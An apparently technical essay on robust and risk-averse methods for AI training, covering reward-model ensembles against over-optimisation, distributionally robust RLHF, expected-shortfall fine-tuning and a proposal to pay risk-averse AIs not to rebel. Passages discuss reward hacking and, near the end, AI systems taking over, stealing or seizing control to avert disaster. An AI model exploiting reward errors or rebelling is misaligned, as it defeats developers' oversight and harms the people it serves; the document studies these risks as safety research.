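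In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a convex set of models. It might specify that every even-numbered observation comes from a fair coin and put no constraint on the odd-numbered ones. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result over the set. The agent can also have a prior over many such hypotheses.

Learning with sets of models is awkward, as a variant of Ellsberg's urn shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is green, the agent receives 100. Otherwise the agent learns only that it isn't green and bets on red or blue for a prize of 100.

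Let $x$ be the chance of blue, which lies between 0 and 2/3. A plan to bet on blue wins if the ball is blue or green, so it is worth 66.7 whatever $x$ is. A plan to bet on red could be worth as little as 33.3, so the agent plans to bet on blue. The ball then turns out not to be green, and the agent updates every model by Bayes' rule. The chance of red is now at least 1/3, while the chance of blue could be zero, so the agent switches to red.

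Kosoy and Appel prevent the switch by keeping two things for each model. The first, $m$, lists the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to add up to one. The second, $b$, is an extra term for the expected payoff from the outcomes that didn't happen. The agent then values a bet with payoffs $f$ at

$$\min_{(m,\,b)} \Big\{\sum_\omega m(\omega) f(\omega) + b\Big\}$$

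In the urn example, $b$ is $100(2/3 - x)$, the expected payoff from a green ball. Blue is worth $100x + 100(2/3 - x)$, or 66.7 for every $x$. Red is worth $33.3 + 100(2/3 - x)$, which falls to 33.3 when $x$ is 2/3. The agent still bets on blue. (The full theory then rescales these values, which doesn't change their order.)

Making the set rectangular would also produce consistent behaviour, but it would add models in which neither green nor blue can be drawn, so the agent would plan to choose red from the start. This would in effect discard the information that exactly 60 balls are blue or green. The extra term preserves that information, but the agent has to remember what it would have received in situations that never arose.

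One criticism is that the payoff for green shouldn't affect the bet once the ball is known not to be green, because that payoff is no longer possible. Kosoy replies that a learning algorithm's guarantees are stated relative to the prior, so the algorithm should act consistently with the prior. She accepts, though, that people sometimes have reason to trust their later judgement more. Her reply is convincing for a developer who has to choose a policy before deployment, because over many such urns, betting on blue wins about two-thirds of the time whatever they contain, while betting on red might win only a third.

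Others ask why the agent should assume the worst, since people don't plan their day around the possibility of a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answers that the prior can include a hypothesis that limits the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that it holds. A hypothesis under which every action leads to the same result doesn't affect the agent's choice. Assuming the worst case also provides a guarantee that assuming the best case couldn't. If the true environment satisfies one of the hypotheses, and the agent can learn hypotheses of that kind, it will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis allows.

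The condition about learning is a serious restriction, because an agent that explores in order to learn may make a mistake it can't undo. Infra-Bayesianism was mainly designed for a different problem, where the agent's set of hypotheses doesn't include the truth. The known results cover cases such as environments where the agent can always return to its starting state, but the general conditions are still unknown.

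## Can training hedge against a wrong reward model?

In the delivery robot example, the loss was known and the wind was unknown. When a language model is trained, nearly all the uncertainty is about the reward. A developer can hedge against a wrong reward model by building the scenario set from reward functions instead of transition probabilities.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, did this for systems that learn from a person's demonstrations. Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, so the method starts from a Bayesian posterior over reward functions $R$. Let $V(\pi, R)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is right. The method maximises

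$$\lambda\, E_R[V(\pi,R)] - (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{ES}_\alpha\big(-V(\pi,R)\big)$$

The second part is the average of $V$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of reward functions. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian average, and setting it to 0 gives pure ES. Because $V$ depends linearly on how often the policy takes each action in each state, the reserve formula for ES turns the problem into a linear programme. This programme doesn't need the rectangular sets that uncertain transitions required.

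In one test, a factory decides whether to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement is expensive, while the cost of doing nothing is usually low but occasionally very high. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy never replaces anything. With $\lambda = 0$ and the tail set to the worst 1% of reward functions, the best policy always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones.

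Brown and colleagues also tried measuring each policy against the demonstrator, which can reverse the choice of policy. Suppose a shortcut crosses one red cell, a detour crosses four white cells, and the demonstrator took the detour. One reward function gives each white cell a penalty of 1 and each red cell a penalty of 10, and another gives them penalties of 5 and 6. The shortcut's total penalty is 10 or 6, and the detour's is 4 or 20, so the shortcut has the better worst case. But the shortcut's penalty could be 6 higher than the demonstrator's, while the detour's is never higher because it is the same route. In the paper's own grid of red and white cells, the cautious policy also took a shortcut through red, and the version measured against the demonstrator avoided red.

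*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous states and actions. The method still needs a distribution over reward functions, and computing one usually requires solving the decision problem repeatedly.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble can substitute for a posterior and takes less compute. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the reward may be wrong.

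In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

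When the system returned the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Neither the minimum nor the variance rule led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

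In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less encouraging conclusion using comparisons made by real people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five separate times. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue.

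Ensembles from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Both kinds beat single reward models, but neither ended reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. Systems tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Every member of the ensemble, and so every model in the scenario set, scored these habits too highly.

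The source of the labels may explain part of the difference between the two studies. If human labelers consistently prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their labels can learn that same bias, whereas random label errors don't give all the models a shared bias.

Taking the minimum score across reward models also makes sense only if the models share a zero point. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. The earlier pair of reward models scored answer A at 12 and 0, and answer B at 6 and 5. If the second model's scores both rise by 20, the minimum becomes 12 for A and 6 for B. Training then favours A instead of B, even though each model still separates the answers by the same margin. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an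 extra training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

Even with that correction, they found the minimum worse than the other rules they tried. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum, calling it simpler and better suited to this kind of uncertainty. One weakness of the minimum is that it takes a separate worst case for each answer. Suppose one model scores A at 10 and B at 0, and another does the reverse. A policy that gives each answer half the time earns an average of 5 whichever model is right. But the minimum score is 0 for both answers, so training would push the policy toward a third answer that scores 2 under both models. Brown and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the whole policy before they look at the tail.

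Ensembles take a lot of memory if every member is a full language model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* gives the members a shared body and separate final layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead estimates the uncertainty of a single trained reward model. Both methods save memory, but ensemble members that share a body will probably share more errors, given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about pretraining.

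Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and got widely varying scores for one correct answer about who created Superman. They propose penalising the policy more for moving towards answers whose scores have a high variance. In a toy case with three answers, a policy that ignored the variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for one that accounted for it. The toy case assumes that errors are independent across answers and average out to zero, which rules out the errors that reward models share and ensembles therefore miss.

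### One formula for three rules

Coste and colleagues' three rules look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one expression. They treat an answer's score $r$ as uncertain, with a distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score an equal chance. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, at a price of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best choice:

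$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{E_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

This is the entropic risk measure with its sign reversed, with $-r$ as the loss and $1/\beta$ as $\theta$, so the earlier algebra gives

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies each probability in $p$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales, which shifts weight towards low scores.

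When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change $p$, and the effective reward is the mean score. As $\beta$ falls to zero, changes become free and the effective reward falls to the minimum. Between these limits we can expand it in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided they are. If the scores follow a normal distribution, everything after the second term is zero. What remains is the variance rule, with a multiple of $1/2\beta$.

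Suppose eight of ten scorers give an answer 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2 and the variance is 2.56. At $\beta = 1$, the effective reward is

$$-\log\big(0.8\,e^{-2} + 0.2\,e^{2}\big) \approx -0.46$$

| $\beta$ | Worst-case weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
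| 0.25 | nearly 100% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

In the last row, the variance formula gives a score far below every scorer's, so it can reverse a unanimous ranking. If all ten scorers give a second answer −3, each rates the first answer higher, but the variance formula ranks the second higher. The formula breaks monotonicity here, as it did for the free lottery ticket.

Hahami and colleagues point out that the formula can fall below the lowest score. They still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give a poor estimate of the distribution's finer details. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. A developer who follows this advice could at least raise any result below the lowest score to that score.

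For simplicity, they use the same $\beta$ for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that the two serve different purposes. This leaves one fewer parameter to tune. It also means that a developer who lets the policy move further from its starting point gets more pessimistic scores, which is appropriate if reward models are less reliable far from that point.

Similar algebra can also produce optimism. Some researchers treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as proportional to the probability that an answer is the best one. Averaging that over the uncertain score gives an effective reward of $+\beta\log E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, or about 1.78 for the ten scorers at $\beta = 1$, which is above the mean. Since the algebra can support either optimism or caution, the argument for caution depends on how training works. Training selects for high scores, so it will find the ones that are too high.

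Neither version helps when all the scorers make the same mistake. If all ten give a flattering but useless answer a score of 2, its effective reward is 2 at every $\beta$.

### Worst value or worst regret

Pessimism about scores can also make training too conservative. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proposes minimising the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward a policy receives and the reward the best policy would have received under the same true reward function.

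For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the reward model's score for answer $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the policy gives that answer. Suppose the true scores may differ from these by a total of at most $\delta$ across all answers. Standard DRO chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected score:

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i\Big\}$$

The worst case takes the whole of $\delta$ off the most likely answer. The regret method instead solves

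$$\min_\pi\Big\{\delta + \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i\Big\}$$

Here the worst case adds $\delta$ to the score of a high-scoring answer to which the policy gives too little probability, so the policy has missed a good one.

Suppose three answers score 4, 3 and 0, and $\delta$ is 2.

| Probabilities of the three answers | Expected score if the reward model is right | Worst expected score | Worst regret |
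|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 75%, 25%, 0% | 3.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The first row shows the result of training without a hedge, the second shows the regret method and the third shows DRO. DRO's penalty depends only on the size of the largest probability, so DRO splits the probability evenly between the top two answers even though the reward model scores the first one higher. The regret method also hedges, but it keeps most of the probability on the first answer.

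Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly, the regret method earns at least as much true reward as DRO. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top answer is better still, so the theorem supports choosing the regret method over DRO without justifying hedging itself. If the first answer is really worth 2 instead of 4, DRO's even split is the best of the three policies.

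A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the training algorithm samples 16 per prompt and adds a bonus to the scores of neglected ones. In the example, a policy that always gives the first answer has $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ equal to 2 for that answer and 3 for the second. A bonus of 2 raises the second answer's score to 5, and training moves probability towards it until $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ is the same for both answers, with 75% on the first and 25% on the second. The "hard" version of the algorithm gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, while the "soft" version spreads it over the sample. The researchers also let $\delta$ grow as the policy moves away from its starting point.

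The experiment trained a language model with half a billion parameters and measured its improvement with a larger reward model that was not used in the policy updates. PPO and GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, used the training reward without a hedge. No method had a KL penalty. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Training reward at that point |
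|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft with growing $\delta$ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Standard DRO did worse than no hedge. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism. That fits the quality of the reward model, which agreed with the held-out model on 85.7% of answer pairs, so its ranking contained a lot of information that DRO's penalty didn't use. The methods performed similarly with a reward model at 95.2% agreement and differed more with one at 73.6%, where over-optimisation was worst.

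The gain from regret depends on which version is used, since the hard version scored below both unhedged methods. The researchers chose the soft version's settings by grid search and gave DRO the same information about $\delta$, so a budget tuned for DRO might have narrowed the gap. The ensembles' low scores are weak evidence against them, because all five members were small models, while the other methods trained on a larger one.

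The bigger limitation is that the evaluation also uses a reward model in place of human judgement. This held-out model labelled the 20,000 comparisons that improved the training reward model, and the researchers used it to set the initial $\delta$ and tune the other settings. A developer with only human judges can't consult them as often, or stop training exactly when the score peaks. If both reward models overrate flattery, both scores can also rise while the answers get worse.

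### Whose preferences?

A reward model that fits its data perfectly can still be wrong for the people who later use the system, if their preferences differ from the annotators'. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, therefore use a scenario set of data distributions around the training data. They start from REBEL, an algorithm that takes two answers to a prompt and adjusts the policy until the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards. Each pair contributes a squared error for the mismatch, and the robust version minimises the worst average error over the scenario set.

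Each method uses one of three kinds of uncertainty set. A KL set gives more weight to preference pairs with larger errors. A chi-squared set also reweights the pairs but limits the variance of the weights, and finding the worst-case weights requires searching over only one number. A Wasserstein set allows the data to shift slightly, which amounts to penalizing policies whose error is sensitive to small changes in the data. In tests on unseen mixtures of preferences, these methods did better than earlier robust and non-robust ones.

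Sahu and Wells also prove a better bound on squared error for robust versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The earlier bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. The new one shrinks like $1/n$, so a hundred times as much data cuts it by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the data cover those features well.

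Reweighting can't add a group of users who are missing from the data, just as it couldn't add the nationwide fall in house prices to the bank's model. A large error on a pair may also reflect either a minority view or an annotator's mistake. R3M, a method that Sahu and Wells describe as complementary, takes the opposite approach by treating a few labels as corrupt and trying to recover the reward function without them.

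### Errors with heavy tails

The most common hedge in RLHF is still the KL penalty on the policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies have arbitrarily high scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but no better true quality than it has.

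Suppose the starting policy's answers score above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for every $x$ above 1, and the highest scores are all reward-model errors. The chance of a score above 1,000 is then one in a billion. A new policy that raises this chance to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 in average score at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 to one in 10,000 instead gives the same gain at a divergence of about 0.0024. True quality barely changes in either case. The entropic measure is infinite for heavy-tailed losses by the same calculation, with an adversary rather than the policy raising the probability of extreme values.

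Training might not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow. They also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

Their tests suggest that open reward models are on the safe side of this line. When one 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for strings that would get extreme scores from it. A policy that used the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out worse ones.

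Light tails don't explain why over-optimisation still happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality. In their example, true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have none. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. But excellent answers are so rare that nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre answers with a large positive error. Those answers have a quality of at most 1, so selecting for still higher scores can't raise average quality above 1.

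Taking the minimum of several reward models would thin out a heavy tail if their errors were independent. With five models whose errors each exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, the chance that all five overshoot by more than 10 is $10^{-15}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ for a single model. The tail of the minimum is still mathematically heavy, so the theorem still applies, but an answer that all five models overrate this much would be hard to find in training. If the models share the same error, taking the minimum does not reduce it.

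A developer can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This works if very high scores are always mistakes. Kwa and colleagues give the counterexample of an AI system that trades shares, where the true reward is profit and profits also have heavy tails. With gains and losses capped, the system would be penalized no more for losing the whole fund than for losing a large sum.

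## Does aversion to bad outcomes make AI systems safer?

Even with the right reward, a system can do well on average but occasionally do very badly. A delivery robot might save a minute on most trips by taking a street where it sometimes hits a cyclist. A developer who wants extra protection against such outcomes can train the robot to minimise the expected shortfall (ES) of its loss instead of its expected loss.

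### Learning from the worst attempts

Developers often train a policy by policy gradient. They let it attempt the task many times, then adjust its parameters so that attempts with large losses become less likely. Let $P(\omega)$ be the probability that the policy produces attempt $\omega$, and let $\nabla$ be the derivative with respect to the parameters. Then

$$\nabla E[L] = E\big[L\,\nabla \log P(\omega)\big]$$

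and each update moves the parameters the opposite way. For ES, we can start from the reserve formula. At the best reserve, which is the VaR $q$, a small change in the reserve has no first-order effect on the cost. So we can hold it fixed and differentiate only the expectation:

$$\nabla \mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[\max(L-q,\,0)\,\nabla \log P(\omega)\big]$$

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, showed that this rule also holds when the distribution of losses has jumps, and extended the approach to other coherent measures. Their method uses a convex programme to find the worst model in the scenario set for a sample of attempts, then weights each attempt in the update as that model does. A second version handles risk measures that are applied step by step. Both versions search only for a local optimum, because the risk can depend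 on the policy's parameters in complicated ways.

The ES rule wastes data. At the 95% level, only about 50 of every 1,000 attempts affect the update.

Aversion to bad outcomes can also stop training altogether. Suppose a robot learning to leave a maze runs out of time in 94% of attempts, for a loss of 10, and finds the exit in the other 6%, for a loss of 0. The 95% VaR is 10 and no attempt has a larger loss, so the gradient is zero. The robot could learn how to get out from the successful attempts, but the training rule doesn't use them. The 95% ES stays at 10 until the robot succeeds more than 95% of the time.

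Ido Greenberg and colleagues called this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They start by training on all attempts and gradually narrow to the worst ones. Meanwhile, a separate sampler generates difficult conditions more often than they normally occur, so the policy can learn from successes under them. The combination worked in some tests where the standard ES gradient failed completely.

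### Language models trained on their worst answers

Chaudhary and colleagues applied ES to RLHF in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). Their method ranks sampled answers by reward and updates the language model on the low-reward ones. On the hardest prompts, the resulting model's answers received a higher average reward than those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

The developer has to fix the tail level before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one model that takes the level as an input, so that a medical service could use a stricter setting than a creative-writing app. A second network predicts the reserve in the ES formula for each prompt and level. The method also has a smoother gradient because it doesn't simply discard the better answers. The additions increase the number of parameters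 by about 1% and training time by about 8%.

They trained the model at tail levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at levels in between. The main experiments used a very small language model with 70 million parameters. In the table, higher scores are better, and mean more harmless answers on the safety task and more positive film reviews on the review task.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
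|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Earlier method, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For film reviews, cautious training on the worst 10% lowers the score for the worst 80%. On the safety task, the most cautious training is better in both columns, so there seems to be little reason to offer a less cautious setting. The review scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of around 0.2, so small differences in those columns mean little.

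A separate language model also judged the answers. On the safety task, it chose answers from models trained for a single level over those from the adjustable model in 52% to 56% of comparisons.

The scores come mainly from learned reward and cost models, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. If the cost model rates a dangerous answer as harmless, that answer won't be in the tail. Very rare harms are also a problem. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of zero. The average cost over the worst 10% of answers is only 0.1, and a training run that samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing the harmful one.

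*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies worst-case training to parts of an answer. The method divides each answer into at most eight pieces, cutting where the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) was uncertain. A piece has a high loss if it turned out worse than predicted during training. The method then trains on the highest weighted average of these losses over a set of allowed weightings.

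One version uses a KL ball of radius 0.01, and the other uses a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1. Both adjustments are small. The KL version adds about 0.14 standard deviations to the average loss, and the chi-squared version adds at most 0.32.

Reweighting raised scores by up to 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, and 2.7 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with the same method without it. Training took 16% to 17% longer. The coding results below include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.

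| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reweighting | 87.8% | 60.6% | 37.8% |
| KL version | 85.4% | 70.2% | 40.5% |
| Chi-squared version | 88.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.8% | 69.4% | 40.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning matches the KL version on LiveCodeBench and nearly matches it on MBPP, so the improvement over the unweighted method is weak evidence that robustness itself caused it. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the chi-squared version solves one more than the unweighted method. These benchmarks also measure whether the model gets problems right, which is only loosely related to whether it avoids serious harm.

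### When the worst case changes nothing

Some tasks have only two outcomes. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If its error rate is $e$, then

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \min\left\{\frac{e}{\alpha},\, 1\right\}$$

This never decreases as $e$ rises, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest ES. Any other law-invariant risk measure gives the same result, because the error rate determines the whole distribution of the loss.

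Weihua Hu and colleagues proved in 2018 that worst cases over divergence balls have this problem in classification. Runtian Zhai and colleagues proved the same for ES in 2021 and showed that choosing between classifiers at random can avoid it. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong about a different third of the inputs. Each has an ES of 1 over the worst third. If we pick one at random for each input, every input has a one-in-three chance of error, so the ES of these expected losses is 1/3. The average error is still 1/3, but it is now spread evenly across the inputs.

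The formula also applies to a language model that gets a pass-or-fail reward for its answers to a prompt. At a tail level of 10%, reducing the failure rate from 50% to 20% leaves the ES at 1, so training does not reward the improvement.

Another solution is to define groups in advance and minimise the average loss of the worst-off group. Suppose 95% of the data come from a majority group and 5% from a minority.

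| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | ES, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 0.78 |
| B | 4% | 10% | 4.3% | 0.86 |

A is better on both the average and the ES, but B is better on the worst-group objective. The rankings differ because the ES is calculated from the largest individual errors, whichever group they fall in, while the worst-group objective is calculated from whole groups.

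Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested this approach, called group DRO, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds appear in front of water. A network can get a good average score by using the background to classify the birds, but then fails on waterbirds photographed over land.

Group DRO alone helped much less than Sagawa and colleagues had hoped. A large network can fit every training photograph almost perfectly, including the rare ones, so every group's training loss is close to zero and the objective has almost no difference between groups to reduce. The network still does badly on new photographs from the rare group. They therefore added regularisation, either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping, so that the network couldn't fit every training photograph. With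 regularisation, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points over ordinary training across three tasks.

In 2022, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported that a simpler method, balancing the groups in the training data, does about as well on common benchmarks. Group-robust preference optimisation, a 2024 method described by Jin and colleagues, applies the idea to language models by maximising performance for the worst-off group when group labels are available. However, the developer has to know which groups matter, and groups without labels get no protection.

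### Paying an AI not to rebel

So far, the caution is in the training objective, and the developer decides what counts as a bad outcome. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a different kind of caution, which is to train AI systems to be risk-averse about the money and computing power they control. The aim is to limit the damage if a system turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend.

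Such an AI might try to take over because it has little to lose. Its developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work, but if the AI is risk-neutral, that could be impossibly expensive. With a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would turn down anything less than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the offer.

Now suppose the AI has CARA utility, $u(w) = 1 - e^{-\theta w}$, where $w$ is its wealth in dollars and $\theta = 0.01$. Its utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of even an enormous prize is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of $x$, it prefers to cooperate when

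$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

The solution is $x > 100\log 51$, so an offer of \$394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, this is equivalent to an income of about 10 cents a day.

Since CARA utility leads to the entropic measure, the same AI behaves as if it doubted its own probabilities, with a KL penalty on each rival model. For a rebellion with a 50% chance of success and an enormous prize, the worst model makes failure almost certain. The expected gain under that model is close to zero, and adding the penalty of $(\log 2)/\theta$ makes the rebellion worth about \$69, however large the prize. If the chance of success is $p$, the rebellion is worth $100\log\frac{1}{1-p}$ dollars.

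| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Sure amount worth the same | Offer needed if the AI is 51% sure of payment | Offer needed if it is 99.5% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$11 | \$22 | \$11 |
| 50% | \$69 | \$393 | \$70 |
| 90% | \$230 | none is enough | \$235 |
| 99% | \$461 | none is enough | \$529 |
| 99.9% | \$691 | none is enough | none is enough |

Caution that comes from an AI's uncertainty about its odds would be less dependable than caution built into its preferences. If uncertainty were the only source of its caution, the AI could become bolder as it learned more about the defences, even if its best estimate of its chances stayed the same. With constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility, it would become bolder only if that estimate rose.

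### Why CARA rather than ES?

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA to rank-dependent rules, which weight each outcome by its place in the order from worst to best. ES is a rank-dependent rule that gives all the weight to the worst fraction of outcomes.

ES would be a poor basis for these deals. An AI that cared only about the worst 5% of cases would value both options in the \$394 example at zero, since each has more than a 5% chance of leaving it with nothing. If its chance of a successful rebellion rose to 96%, it would value rebellion at a fifth of the prize, which no modest payment could match. A rank-dependent rule can avoid this second problem by using a bounded utility function, but ES alone doesn't have one.

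They object to the whole family mainly because its rules violate a standard axiom of expected utility. An agent with such preferences may reverse its own plans, as the bank did when it bought the insurance it had planned to refuse. Someone could exploit these reversals, and a sophisticated AI might notice the problem and abandon its caution.

ES also has a problem with repeated bets. An agent that uses the 95% ES refuses a single bet that wins \$100 with a 60% chance and loses \$100 otherwise, because the worst 5% of cases average a loss of \$100. But it would accept 1,000 such independent bets together, because even the worst 5% of totals average a gain of about \$13,600. A thousand copies of the AI might therefore agree that they should all gamble. A CARA agent with $\theta = 0.01$ values one bet at about −\$27 and 1,000 of them at about −\$27,000, so it refuses either way.

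Choices under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) don't depend on wealth or on other independent risks, so a trainer can tell which choice is correct without knowing the AI's estimate of its own wealth. The AI also doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest a way to add constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to ordinary reinforcement learning. The developer pays the AI during training, and the payments rise faster than the reward, so that each extra unit of reward adds the same utility. The policy with the highest expected reward then also has the highest expected CARA utility. A weakness is that an AI that cared only about the reward, and not the money, would behave the same way during training.

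The method also needs more than two possible rewards. With only one reward for passing and one for failing, every AI that wants the larger reward maximises its chance of passing, whatever its attitude to risk. ES was useless for choosing a classifier for the same reason.

### Would the bargain hold?

Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI will rebel if its rebellion is almost certain to succeed, because nobody can convince it that payment is even more likely. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their real goals or help to align their successors. Paying for alignment research is difficult when nobody can yet tell whether the work is good, so they suggest deferring payment until people can judge it. If that takes five years, the offer in the earlier example rises from \$394 to about \$633.

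Too much caution can also lead an AI to steal. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of \$394 or try to steal \$10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates when its level of caution, $\theta$, is 0.01, but steals when $\theta$ is above about 0.07.

Companies also want their AI systems to take some worthwhile risks. The proposed solution is to make the AI cautious only about its own resources. Hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money, and an AI company could do the same with its AI.

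A more serious objection is that an AI with CARA utility might take over just to prevent a disaster. CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one, and it falls exponentially as outcomes get worse. With $\theta = 0.01$, an AI would give up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000. This is the same problem the entropic measure has with heavy tails.

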